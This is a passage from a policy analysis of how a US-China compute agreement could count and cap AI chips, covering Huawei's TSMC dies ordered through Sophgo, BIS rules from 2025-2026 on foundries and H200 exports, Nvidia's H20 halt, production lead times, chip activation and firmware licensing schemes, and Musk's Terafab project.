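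In November 2024 the US government ordered TSMC to stop shipping chips of 7 nanometers or below to China (Harrison 2024, *The Chip Blockade Tightens*). In its letter, the House committee also credits the Commerce Department with holding TSMC accountable, but the April 2025 Reuters report it cites for this was about a possible fine of $1 billion or more.

Each 910C uses two dies, so 2.9 million dies would make up to 1.45 million 910Cs, with about as much computing power as 1.1 million H100s. That is more than 5% of the world's stock at the end of 2025, although some dies will have failed in packaging. At Nvidia's average price, $500 million would have bought only 20,000 H100s, so these orders would have looked minor under a reporting threshold set in dollars.

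Comparing the foundry's records with the customer's declaration would not have exposed the problem. If a compute agreement had been in force, TSMC had reported 2.9 million dies for Sophgo, and Sophgo had declared the same number, the figures would have matched even though Huawei declared none of the dies. The designer named on an order may not be the company the chips are for. Broadcom also orders TPUs under its own name, but everyone involved knows that they are Google's design.

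An agency would have had a better chance of detecting the diversion if Sophgo had been required to account for the dies after delivery. It could have asked which plant packaged the dies, what model name the finished chips carried, and who bought them. If Sophgo could show few products made from the almost three million large dies it had received, the agency would have had good reason to be suspicious.

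### The foundry rule of January 2025

BIS responded in January 2025 with an interim rule on due diligence by foundries. A foundry must presume that a processor made at 16 nanometers or below is a restricted AI chip that needs a license, even if the customer describes it as something else. The presumption does not apply if BIS has approved the designer. Its first list of approved designers included Nvidia, AMD, Amazon and Google's parent, Alphabet. A foundry can also overcome the presumption if it packages the chip itself outside China, or a packaging company approved by BIS does so, and the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. (An H100 has 80 billion.)

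BIS created another category, authorized designers, mainly for companies from Taiwan and US allies that it had not yet approved. A foundry may make chips for them under lighter conditions, but it must collect information about who they are and report to BIS every quarter.

The rule would have made the Sophgo orders much harder to place. As a Chinese company, Sophgo would not have qualified as a trusted designer, so the foundry or an approved packaging company would have had to confirm the transistor count. Each computing die in a 910C measures about 665 square millimeters. Even at half the transistor density of SMIC's best process, a die of that size would hold around 38 billion transistors, which is over the limit.

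The rule is poorly suited to counting the world's chips, though. Its quarterly reports cover designers that BIS does not yet fully trust and leave out approved ones such as Nvidia, whose chips provide most of the world's AI computing power. The reports also go only to the US government, and SMIC has no reason to file them. A compute agreement could keep the quarterly form and the identity checks, but it would have to extend them to every designer and share the totals with both governments.

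The Trump administration kept the rule in May 2025, when it announced that it was ending a broader AI chip export rule that BIS had also issued in January. But BIS can revise an interim rule, and this one set stricter conditions for authorized designers from April 2026. Foundries may no longer report on the same terms in December 2026.

### Why each side would doubt the other's reports

American officials would expect Huawei to hide both chips and suppliers. Huawei's public statements would not reassure them, because the company has reasons to understate its output and reasons to overstate it. In June 2025 its chief executive said the United States was exaggerating Huawei's achievements, according to a Reuters report that the House Select Committee on China cites. By the autumn of 2026 another Huawei leader, Eric Xu, was saying that Ascend chips outsold Nvidia's in China, though the company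 acknowledged that data on Nvidia's share were hard to gather (ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026)). A cap would give Huawei a new reason to underreport its chips.

Honest reporting could also harm Huawei. A truthful declaration for 2025 would probably include hundreds of thousands of chips with TSMC dies, and American prosecutors could treat it as an admission of export violations. Washington could also use a list of suppliers to decide which companies to sanction next. Treaty confidentiality rules would not be enough, since the US government would itself receive the data. Both governments would need to promise in the agreement not to use declarations to punish past export violations or choose targets for sanctions.

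China would also have reasons for doubt. American companies own most of the world's AI chips, and no outside buyer can confirm Amazon's count of its Trainium chips. China might not trust TSMC's figures either, after the US government ordered TSMC to cut off Chinese customers. It has also seen American estimates of Huawei's capacity rise from 200,000 chips to a few million within six months.

Inspectors could gather evidence that does not depend on either side's statements by choosing chips at random and opening them. TechInsights has opened Huawei's chips, and in October 2025 it found TSMC dies in the 910C too, along with memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. If 5% of the chips that Huawei declared as Chinese-made had foreign dies, opening 60 at random would have about a 95% chance of revealing at least one.

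This would test where Huawei's dies came from, but not how many chips it had made. Memory records could help estimate that number. Patel and colleagues estimate that China obtained 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory, 11.4 million of them directly from Samsung. A 910C uses eight stacks, so 13 million would be enough for about 1.6 million chips. Samsung and SK Hynix also supply Nvidia, whose Blackwell chips use eight stacks each. With South Korea's cooperation, inspectors could use the two suppliers' sales records to check past output in both China and the United States. The method would not work for the 950PR, or for chips with memory from CXMT.

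Paper records are weaker evidence. Avellar and Grunewald describe how auditors could follow a random sample of chips through contracts, shipping papers and warehouse logs. They rate this method's effectiveness as low, because companies can forge documents and hide behind obscure corporate structures. They rate checks on who owns a customer as medium. Ownership checks might still have missed Sophgo, because its known affiliate was Bitmain, a maker of cryptocurrency mining equipment. Comparing the order with the customer's line of business would not have raised suspicion, since Sophgo was a chip designer ordering chips.

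Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspections as highly effective but invasive. Inspectors looking for orders placed under another company's name would learn most at packaging plants, where they could see which dies went into which company's chips. China would presumably want the same access to the plants that package Nvidia's chips. Many of those plants are in Taiwan, so the United States and China would have to agree on inspectors whom Taiwan would admit.

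## The 2026 US rule that ties chip sales to China to sales at home

Since January 2026, the number of AI chips a company may export from the United States to China has depended on how many of them American customers have received. This limit is the closest existing equivalent to a cap calculated from designers' shipment data, although BIS designed it as an export control and China had no say in it.

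On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X could be sold to China in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government, according to a legal analysis on JD Supra. The policy took effect on January 15 through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Until then, the bureau had reviewed applications to export such chips under a presumption of denial, meaning it normally refused them. It now decides case by case if the chip and the exporter meet the rule's conditions.

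### What an exporter must certify

A chip qualifies if its total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H200 performs about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is roughly

2,000 × 8 = 16,000.

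The MI325X is just under the limit, at about 20,900. Nvidia's Blackwell chips are more than twice as fast as the H200 and do not qualify. A chip must also have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, so a designer can't use this route for a new chip made for China.

An H100 has the same TPP as an H200, about 16,000, so dividing any chip's TPP by 16,000 gives roughly its H100-equivalents. US law already defines a unit of computing power that a compute agreement could use, although, like the H100-equivalent, it relies on peak specifications.

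The exporter has to make nine certifications, and most of them depend on somebody else's records.

| What the exporter must certify or supply | Who has the records |
|---|---|
| Units shipped to US customers for use in the United States, and the chip's specifications | Designer; customers for the place of use |
| Exports will not delay US orders or take foundry capacity from US customers | Designer and foundry |
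| China's total is at most 50% of the US total | Designer, plus any other exporter |
| No military, weapons-related or blacklisted users | Chinese buyer |
| How the buyer screens its own customers | Chinese buyer |
| A list of remote users from China and seven other places | Chinese buyer |
| Limits on what cloud customers may do with the chips and with models trained on them | Chinese buyer |
| Physical security at the site | Chinese buyer |
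| An independent laboratory will test every shipment | Laboratory |

The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there, and have no financial stake in any party to the sale. It confirms that the chips' processing performance, memory and connection speeds do not exceed what the exporter declared. It can test a sample, as long as it picks the chips itself. This is a good check against a seller that labels a faster chip as an H200, but it does not verify the number of chips sold at home, on which the 50% limit depends.

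BIS is responsible for checking that number and promises to "routinely confirm the accuracy of relevant elements" by any methods it considers appropriate. The exporter must supply evidence, but the rule does not specify what kind or require a matching record from TSMC or a packaging plant. BIS expected about 100 more license applications a year and estimated that the extra paperwork would take 28.3 hours in total. That works out to about 17 minutes per application, an implausibly low estimate for nine certifications.

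### Half of what?

Suppose American customers have received 100,000 of a chip since its launch. The most that exporters may send to China is

100,000 × 0.5 = 50,000.

In the rule's introduction, BIS describes this limit as a comparison of the number of units shipped. The binding text uses total TPP instead, and counts US shipments from the first commercial delivery to the date of the license application. The two methods give the same result for a single chip model, because every chip of that model has the same TPP, but other ways of counting give very different results.

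| How the chips are counted | Limit on exports of this chip |
|---|---|
| One model, all US shipments since launch | 50,000 |
| Pooled with a weaker model, by TPP | 62,500 |
| Pooled with a weaker model, by number of chips | 100,000 |
| US shipments in the past year only | 5,000 |
| Designer's own chips included | 60,000 |
| Two exporters each use the whole limit | 100,000 |

The pooled figures assume that American customers also received 100,000 units of a model with a TPP of 4,000, and that the exporter sends China only the stronger chip, with a TPP of 16,000. The two models' US shipments have a combined TPP of 2 billion, and half of that, 1 billion, equals 62,500 of the stronger chips. The rule's phrase "the same advanced computing commodities" suggests a separate limit for each model. But the rule identifies a commodity by five specifications, including power consumption, and Nvidia sells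 the H200 in 700-watt and 600-watt versions, so an exporter could reasonably ask whether those are one product or two.

The choice of period matters most for old chips. The 5,000 in the table assumes that American customers bought only 10,000 in the past year, as happens when they move to a newer generation. Because the rule counts sales from launch, the limit never shrinks. China could buy many more H200s in a year than the United States does, using the allowance built up by American purchases in 2024 and 2025.

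The rule counts chips shipped to "customers", so chips that a designer keeps for itself do not seem to count. Counting them would make little difference to Nvidia but a large one to Amazon. Amazon's Trainium2 has a TPP of about 10,500 by Epoch AI's conversion, which is well within the processing limit, though Amazon has shown no sign of wanting to sell it to China. On a literal reading, Amazon's allowance would be zero, because it has sold no Trainium2 chips in the United States. If the 1.4 million it keeps for itself counted, the allowance could be as much as half that number, or 700,000, provided they were all in the United States.

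The chips must also be for use in the United States, which is the requirement Nvidia is least able to verify from its invoices. If 10,000 of the 100,000 chips in the example had ended up in Malaysia, the correct limit would be 45,000.

### When a server builder exports

Many Nvidia chips go from TSMC to server plants in Asia without entering the United States. Chips going to China under this rule cannot take that route because, as Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) points out, exports from other countries still face a presumption of denial. An H200 has to enter the United States, pass the laboratory's test and leave again. This is inconvenient for Nvidia, but it lets US customs officers record every licensed chip at the border.

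A US server builder such as Dell could also apply for a license, and it would have to report how many of the chips American customers had received. Dell knows how many H200s it has sold, but only Nvidia could know the national total. Nvidia does not publish that figure, and the rule does not require Nvidia to share it with Dell.

If Dell used only its own sales, it would understate the limit. If Dell and Nvidia each used the national total and ignored the other's exports, they could together send China 100,000 chips when the limit was 50,000. BIS sees both applications, so it can catch the mistake, but it would do better to calculate the limit itself. Nvidia could report US shipments of each model to BIS every quarter. BIS would then keep a running balance for the model and deduct the chips covered by each license, whoever applied.

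### $2.4 billion of sales, then a halt

China was slow to buy Nvidia's H200 chips. When BIS issued the rule, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) cited a claim by David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, that China was "rejecting" the H200. Nvidia reported its first shipments to China more than seven months later, and still forecast no data center revenue from the country (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*).

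Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on November 17 that the company sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended in October. She also said that Nvidia had stopped shipping them, which raised doubts about the future of the arrangement, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) identifies the licensed products as Hopper chips.

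The sales show that BIS granted licenses, but US law keeps license applications confidential. Hopper chips likely sell for an average of $25,000 to $30,000 each, so $2.4 billion would buy 80,000 to 96,000 of them. For the sales to stay within the 50% limit, American customers must have received at least 160,000 to 192,000 of the same chip.

The limit probably never held Nvidia back. Nvidia sold about four million Hopper chips outside China, and if only a tenth of those were H200s for use in the United States, the limit would be 200,000. China's reluctance and the slow start did more to keep sales to China low, so nobody has yet seen how well the calculation works when a company has a strong reason to dispute it.

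### What changed in November

The January rule counts chips sent to China but not chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company needed a license to own chips abroad, as BIS guidance confirmed in May (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), but it could rent the same chips from a Malaysian data center without one.

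An interim rule that took effect on November 19, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), closes much of that gap. Sellers now need a license if they know that chips will go to a data center, anywhere in the world, that provides a "significant" amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a total TPP of 12 million, which is

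12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 H100s.

Linked data centers count as one, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by spreading a customer's work over several buildings. If a data center starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold after the chips are sold, its owner or operator may need a license even if they had no part in the original export. Commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops use, are exempt.

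The rule also requires licenses for AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick considers the risk of diversion "higher-than-normal" (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Buyers with American headquarters are exempt, but whoever sells or transfers the chips to them must file a report. For example, a Malaysian reseller that supplied Microsoft's local subsidiary might have to report the sale to Washington. In 2024, Cheng found no precedent for making foreign companies report resales among themselves, but this requirement comes fairly close to one.

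Under the rule's text, data centers that were already serving Chinese companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get the new licenses. Other sellers do not get this grace period, although some shipments already on their way have 30 days. Johnson instead writes that companies with pending or ongoing chip sales have 90 days.

The rule's summary lists no change that withdraws the January policy on direct sales to China. After the November 19 summit, Bessent still described the H200 as the most advanced chip China could buy under license. The 50% limit therefore appears to remain in force, although Nvidia is not shipping anything under it.

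### Two wider proposals

In March 2026, Commerce Department officials had a much broader rule in draft, which would require companies to get permission for virtually all exports of AI accelerators, according to Bloomberg's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026). Bloomberg cautioned that the department might change the draft substantially or shelve it. A spokesperson acknowledged internal discussions but ruled out a return to the Biden administration's "burdensome" AI chip export rule, according to Axios' *Nvidia and AMD chips could be subject to U.S. approvals*.

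Worldwide licensing is not in force. The November rule removed the worldwide requirement that the Biden administration wrote and the Trump administration never enforced, and replaced it with requirements for particular countries and uses. If the March draft had become law, it would have produced the best record of chip exports any government has had, because license applications list quantities and end users.

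The Chip Security Act, which a House committee approved in March 2026, would instead require sellers to report evidence of diversion or tampering, in addition to its location checks. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current session ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What sellers report |
|---|---|---|
| January rule on sales to China | Appears unchanged; Nvidia not shipping | US shipments, ratio of exports, specifications, details of the buyer |
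| November rule on remote access | In force | License application for sales above the threshold |
| November rule on five countries | In force | License application, or a report if the buyer is American |
| March draft on worldwide licensing | Not in force | License application for almost every export |
| Chip Security Act | Bill, approved by a House committee | Evidence of diversion or tampering |

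### Export law as a trial of treaty reporting

Avellar and Grunewald argue that export controls are a chance to test methods that could later be used to monitor an international AI agreement. The January rule supports this in one respect. To sell $2.4 billion of chips under it, Nvidia had to give BIS a figure for US shipments of the same model, so at least one designer has presumably produced the kind of count a compute agreement would need.

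BIS could use that figure for more than the rule requires. It could ask TSMC how many H200s it packaged, compare that number with Nvidia's worldwide shipments and stock, and measure the unexplained difference. The H200 is a good chip to start with because it is an older model and most of its production is probably finished. If the two companies' records differed by 5% for one well-documented chip, negotiators would know that a 1% tolerance in a treaty was too strict.

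The trial would have a serious flaw, though. Under the January rule, a designer gains by overstating its US shipments, because a higher figure lets it sell more to China, but under a treaty cap it would gain by understating them. BIS could catch an inflated figure by asking for delivery receipts and finding some missing. That check would not detect 100,000 chips that a company left out of its declaration, because BIS would not know to ask for their receipts.

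BIS may also be too small for the job. Avellar and Grunewald describe its budget as relatively small and its technology as outdated. The Trump administration has asked Congress for $450 million for the agency in 2027, but they do not expect this to close the gap, and the money has to cover controls on every kind of product with both civilian and military uses. They want BIS-accredited private auditors to do much of the checking, but no accreditation system exists yet. The independent laboratories in the January rule are a small step in that direction. It is also telling that the Treasury and the National Security Council, rather than BIS, wrote the agency's November rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

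China would object that the United States controls the whole system. Only BIS sees the shipment figures, and only American laboratories may do the tests. BIS can also change the terms at any time. It put both of the 2026 rules into effect without first asking for comments, and is accepting comments on the second until January 19, 2027, two months after that rule took effect. Exporters have to accept this, but China would not sign an agreement that the other party could change on its own. A treaty version would need a fixed formula and a body that gave both governments the same figures.

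The largest gap is in chips that never leave the United States. Under the January rule, applicants must report US shipments of a chip model only when they seek to export that model to China. Blackwell chips are too powerful to qualify, so no application under the rule will ever require Nvidia to count its US sales of them. Google and Amazon can fill American data centers with their own chips without filing anything. Worldwide licensing would not have changed this, and neither would the Chip Security Act, because both apply to exports. American hyperscalers own about 71% of the world's AI computing power, so even a complete count of exported chips could miss most of the computing power China would want an agreement to measure. Closing that gap would require a domestic reporting law.

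## What a designer can stop: the halt of Nvidia's H20

Nvidia designed the H20, a scaled-down version of its Hopper chips, mainly for China. At first, it could usually sell the chip there without a license. In August 2025, Nvidia reportedly told suppliers to stop work on it. This case helps test whether designers can cap output or, as the difficulty of controlling factories suggests, only report it.

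### From the license requirement to the halt

On April 9, 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a license to export the H20 to China. Five days later, it added that the requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia (2025) said in a securities filing that it expected charges of up to about $5.5 billion for inventory, purchase commitments and related reserves. It was unclear whether the government would grant any licenses, according to Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*.

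The charge came to $4.5 billion in the results Nvidia (2025) published in May. The company had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the requirement took effect and could not ship another $2.5 billion.

Dividing these sums by an estimated price per chip gives rough chip counts. Shortly before Nvidia disclosed the requirement, the think tank IFP wrote that Chinese companies had about 1.3 million H20s on order for $16 billion, or roughly $12,300 each.

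| H20 chips in 2025 | Value | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Sold from late January until the license requirement | $4.6 billion | 370,000 |
| Blocked from shipping in the same quarter | $2.5 billion | 200,000 |
| Sold to a customer outside China, May to July | $650 million | 53,000 |
| Nvidia's estimate of what it could ship to China, August to October | $2 billion to $5 billion | 160,000 to 410,000 |
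| Sold under the new licenses by late October | $50 million | 4,000 |

The US government began granting export licenses for the H20 in the summer. Fortune (2025) dates the first licenses to July, but a later filing by Nvidia dates them to August. August is more likely, because in Nvidia's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) on August 27, Colette Kress, then the chief financial officer, said that the government had begun reviewing applications in late July and that some customers had received licenses in the previous few weeks.

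By then China's government was urging companies not to use the chip. Nvidia responded by telling suppliers, including Samsung and Amkor, to stop work on the H20, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Asks Suppliers to Halt H20 Work, Information Says* (2025). TrendForce's *NVIDIA Reportedly Asks Samsung, Amkor, and Foxconn to Pause H20 Production* (2025) adds Foxconn and says that Amkor handled advanced packaging while Samsung supplied high-bandwidth memory. Both accounts rely on The Information, which did not name its sources, so they are not independent evidence.

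Kress's comments a few days later are consistent with it. She said Nvidia had shipped nothing to China under the licenses but had supply ready, and could build more H20s if more orders and licenses arrived. Few did, and by late October Nvidia had earned only about $50 million from licensed H20 sales, according to a summary of its accounts by Game Industry Library (2025).

Washington blocked shipments of the H20, Beijing discouraged purchases, and Nvidia, if the report is right, stopped production. Because Nvidia could hardly sell the chip anyway, the halt is no evidence that it would willingly give up chips that customers were waiting for, as it would have to under a cap.

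The halt also left Nvidia with a stock of finished or nearly finished chips, perhaps hundreds of thousands, judging by Kress's estimate of possible sales. These chips still existed after the accounting charge, as Intel's Gaudi inventory did. Between May and July, Nvidia sold $650 million of H20s outside China and gained $180 million by releasing reserves for H20 inventory.

### How long an order takes to become a chip

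Nvidia commits to production long before it knows what customers will buy. It forecasts demand, then reserves capacity at foundries, packaging plants and memory makers, sometimes paying deposits or premiums. The foundry later starts processing the wafers, which spend months in the factory before packaging and assembly.

A designer that stops ordering therefore keeps receiving chips. Suppose it receives 10,000 a week and each chip spends 16 weeks in process. On the day it stops, the number of unfinished chips is

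10,000 × 16 = 160,000.

These will keep arriving for almost four months unless somebody pays to scrap or store them. (The calculation ignores defects and assumes that the designer had been starting chips at a constant rate.)

Even a partial cut is hard to make quickly. At 10,000 a week, the designer makes 520,000 chips a year. If an agreement immediately halved its allowance to 260,000 a year, the 160,000 chips already in process would use up 62% of the first year's allowance within 16 weeks. That would leave 100,000 for the other 36 weeks, or about 2,800 a week.

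Real production can take much longer than 16 weeks. In its filing for the quarter ending April 26, 2026, Nvidia disclosed that lead times for its supplies had sometimes exceeded 12 months. On the August 2025 call, the analyst CJ Muse put the time from "wafer in to rack out" at 12 months, which includes building the server racks. This is not an official cycle time, because Muse assumed it in his question and Jensen Huang did not address it in his answer.

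If it is about right, the amount of work in process is enormous. Kress said on the same call that factories were producing about 1,000 racks a week of Nvidia's newest system, with 72 GPUs in each. At a steady 72,000 GPUs a week, the pipeline would hold

72,000 × 52 ≈ 3.7 million GPUs,

compared with about 1.2 million if the process took 16 weeks. Each of these GPUs is more than twice as fast as an H100, so the larger figure would equal more than a third of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Many of the GPUs would exist only as half-processed wafers, or as finished packages awaiting a rack.

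If production took 12 months, the designer in the example would have 520,000 unfinished chips, twice its new allowance. It could cancel every future order and still break the cap in the first year. An agreement would have to start the cap at least one production cycle after signature, or make designers store or destroy the excess. A delayed start would lead designers to rush to place orders before the deadline, which governments could prevent by freezing orders at the level of an earlier date.

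Contracts add to the delay, because Nvidia cannot cancel some of its orders. It warned in the same filing that if demand fell, it might not be able to reduce its supply commitments "in time, at the same rate, or at all". Those commitments have since grown to $390 billion (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*). A cap that made a tenth of these purchases useless would affect $39 billion, almost nine times the H20 charge. Nvidia might not lose all of that, since suppliers could sell some of the capacity to others, but it would have a strong reason to fight the cap or demand compensation.

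### The case for limiting output through designers

A designer still has real power over its own chips. Foundries such as TSMC build to order, and only Nvidia may lawfully order Nvidia's designs. If Nvidia stopped ordering, lawful production would end once the chips already in process were finished. A factory that secretly made extra copies would struggle to sell them to large customers, who want warranties and software support from Nvidia.

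As with reporting, the US government could act through American designers without negotiating with Taiwan. If the account of the H20 halt is right, Nvidia itself instructed suppliers in the United States, South Korea and Taiwan. A handful of designers account for most of the world's AI computing power, so a few legal directives could reduce most of the orders for AI chips.

These are good reasons to give designers a part in a cap. They show that a designer can limit what it orders, which differs slightly from limiting what a factory makes. Nvidia doesn't have inspectors at every production line, so it has to rely largely on its suppliers' records to know whether they have stopped production.

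Stopping one stage of production can also leave the earlier stages' output intact. Even if packaging plants and memory makers halted all work on a chip, finished dies could sit in a warehouse and be made into chips later, as Huawei's production from stockpiled TSMC dies shows. A stop order should therefore require the foundry to declare finished dies and unfinished wafers, and inspectors should check that neither moves to another packaging plant.

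### Capacity that goes to another chip

Even if every H20 supplier had obeyed Nvidia at once, the world's output of AI chips might not have fallen. In favor of restricting the H20, IFP argued that Nvidia could not make enough chips to meet demand, so it could use the production capacity allocated to Chinese orders to make H100s or Blackwell chips for the United States and its allies instead. That shift is a benefit under an export control, but it would defeat the purpose of a cap on the world's computing power.

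Swapping models could even raise the total. At about 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, an H20 has roughly 15% of an H100's peak speed. If factories made 100,000 H100s in place of 100,000 H20s, the declared output would rise from

100,000 × 0.15 = 15,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

The practical gain from replacing H20s with H100s would depend on the work. IFP estimates that the H20 is 20% faster than the H100 for inference, so a company that only runs existing models would lose slightly from the swap. A cap measured in H100-equivalents would still allow very few replacements for the halted H20s.

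Nvidia's results for May to July 2025 fit IFP's argument. H20 revenue fell by $4 billion from the previous quarter, but data center revenue grew, and Blackwell revenue rose by 17%. This is weak evidence that capacity moved from the H20 to Blackwell, because Nvidia had planned to expand Blackwell production anyway.

Capacity that one designer gives up can also go to a rival. Suppose a packaging plant can finish 100,000 AI chips a month, of which Nvidia takes 60,000 and Broadcom takes 40,000 for Google. If Nvidia gives up capacity for 20,000 chips to comply with its limit and Broadcom takes it, the plant still finishes 100,000 a month, and the only lasting effect is on Nvidia's market share.

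The switch may take months, because the rival needs a finished design, enough memory, and wafers from a suitable process. But demand for AI chips is strong enough that a foundry is unlikely to leave scarce capacity idle. If every designer had a quota, the total would fall, as long as no designer outside the agreement could order the spare capacity. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that TSMC dominates advanced packaging, so most of the spare capacity would at least be easy to locate.

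A limit on production at the chip plants would prevent the problem directly, which is one reason the draft superintelligence treaty would halt production there. Quotas could then divide the permitted total among designers, while the plants enforced that total. Without the plant limit, each quota would only be a designer's promise about its own share of the plants' output.

### Chips that need a code to work

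A designer might also limit how many chips work, without controlling how many the factory makes. Engineers first developed this idea, called hardware metering, to stop factories from making and selling extra copies of a design.

In 2007 Yousra Alkabani and Farinaz Koushanfar proposed chips that start up locked. Tiny differences in manufacturing put each chip into one of a very large number of starting states. The factory reads the state and sends it to the designer, who alone knows the sequence of inputs that leads from there to normal operation. A sequence that unlocks one chip won't unlock the others, so the designer has to issue one for every working chip and can count how many there are.

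The following year Jarrod Roy, Koushanfar and Igor Markov published EPIC, a scheme that adds logic gates throughout the circuit so that the chip computes correctly only with the right key. Each chip generates its own cryptographic keys, and the designer encrypts the activation code for that chip alone.

Activation would largely solve the problem of work in process. If the designer in the earlier example stopped issuing codes on the day it stopped ordering, 160,000 chips would still come out of the factory, but none would run. Inspectors would have to track the locked chips, because someone could activate them later.

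The original schemes, however, protect an honest designer from a dishonest factory. Under a cap, the designer itself may want more chips than the agreement allows, and it could issue extra codes to activate them. To prevent this, an international agency would need to approve each code or hold a second key, so that neither the designer nor the agency could activate a chip alone.

A renewable license can limit a chip that is already running, unlike activation after manufacture, which happens only once. James Petrie proposed in 2024 that firmware, the low-level software built into a chip, should disable the chip unless it has a current license from a regulator. The owner would load the license as a small signed file, which the chip could check without an internet connection. When the license expired, the chip would stop until the owner loaded a new one.

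Petrie argued that some existing chips, apparently including the H100, already have the security features this needs and could receive it in a firmware update within about a year. The update would make it possible to limit chips that designers have already sold, which changing orders cannot do. But owners would have to install it, and those with something to hide would have a strong reason not to. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight agreement proposals and list firmware licensing in three of them and "kill-switches" in four.

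Nobody has shown that either method would withstand a government with plenty of money and physical possession of the chips. Researchers have broken many published locking schemes. Petrie acknowledged that physical attacks could defeat firmware licensing too, though such attacks might be expensive and hard to repeat on thousands of chips. Locks could make it harder to cheat on an agreement, but its drafters should not assume that an unlicensed chip is unusable.

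Nvidia objects to such controls for other reasons. In its 2026 filing, it warned that a government mandate for tracking or throttling could make its chips less secure, expose the company to liability and reduce demand. Nvidia has already had this problem with demand for the H20. After members of Congress proposed mandatory features for AI chips, but while the proposals were not yet law, China's government publicly questioned whether the H20 had built-in vulnerabilities. Nvidia denied that it did, but said the accusation had discouraged customers.

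The same suspicion would make it hard for the United States and China to agree on who issues licenses. If either government could renew them alone, each could license as many of its own chips as it liked. If both had to approve each renewal, either could shut down the other's data centers by refusing. Renewing licenses automatically unless an agreed body found a violation would reduce that danger, but it would also make the licenses slower to use for enforcing a cap.

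### Designers with their own factories

A company that both designs and manufactures its chips can stop production without asking a foundry. Intel, for example, designs AI chips and owns factories, although it has used TSMC to make its Gaudi chips. The largest planned project of this kind is Terafab, through which Elon Musk's companies intend to make chips for Tesla, SpaceX and the AI company xAI. Musk announced it in March 2026, and Intel agreed to help design and build it, according to Engadget's *Intel gets on board with Musk's Terafab project*.

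SpaceX and Tesla plan to invest an initial $16.8 billion in a 100-million-square-foot complex in Grimes County, Texas. It would make, package and test processors and memory (AutoTechInsight's *SpaceX and Tesla invest $16.8 billion in Texas AI chip complex*). Musk expects it to be the largest building in the world (ABC News' *What to know about Elon Musk's massive $16.8 billion chip factory* (2026)). In October he gave 2028 as the target for volume production and called the schedule "very aggressive" (Reuters' *SpaceX and Tesla's Terafab Targets 2028 For Volume Chip Production* (2026)).

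Terafab eventually aims to make enough chips each year to use one terawatt (1,000 gigawatts) of power. If each chip used 1.74 kilowatts, as in Microsoft's Maia 300 racks, that would be about 575 million chips, 22 times the number of high-end accelerators that DIGITIMES expects the whole industry to ship in 2027. Terafab's chips may use much less power each, and some are for robots, but the goal is not a sound basis for estimating the factory's output in its first years.

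A smaller plant may matter sooner. Tesla plans to spend about $3 billion on a research factory at its existing Texas campus, with an output of just a few thousand wafers a month, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla to Spend $3 Billion on Chip Fab, Taps Intel for Support* (2026). If a wafer holds 60 large dies, 3,000 wafers a month would yield at most

3,000 × 60 × 12 ≈ 2.2 million dies a year.

That is not far below the 2.9 million dies that TSMC reportedly made for Huawei through Sophgo. Tesla plans to use the plant to test new processes, so defects and experiments would probably use up most of the wafers. Still, an agreement that exempted "research" factories could exempt many AI chips.

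The distinction between reporting output and limiting it is much weaker for a designer like this. Terafab's managers could stop starting new wafers, hold unfinished ones, or close the packaging line without canceling a foundry contract. No rival could take the idle capacity unless SpaceX and Tesla offered it. Chips in process would still be a problem, but the company bound by the cap would control the factory where they were being made.

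A complex that makes its own processors and memory and packages them on site would also control the records. It could produce a full set of matching figures that were all false, and no outside supplier's count would contradict them. Outsiders would still have records of what went into the complex. Koopmanschap and Barten note that one company, ASML, makes all the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest features on advanced chips. Its delivery records would help inspectors estimate how many wafers a factory could process, but not how many it actually processed. Intel's engineers would know more, at least while they were helping to run the project.

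Inspectors would need to count finished chips as they left the complex. This would be easier than following dies from a Taiwanese foundry to a packaging plant in another country, because every production step would be on one site. Terafab is still at an early stage, so the US government could require counting points at the exits of the packaging lines before they produce any chips.
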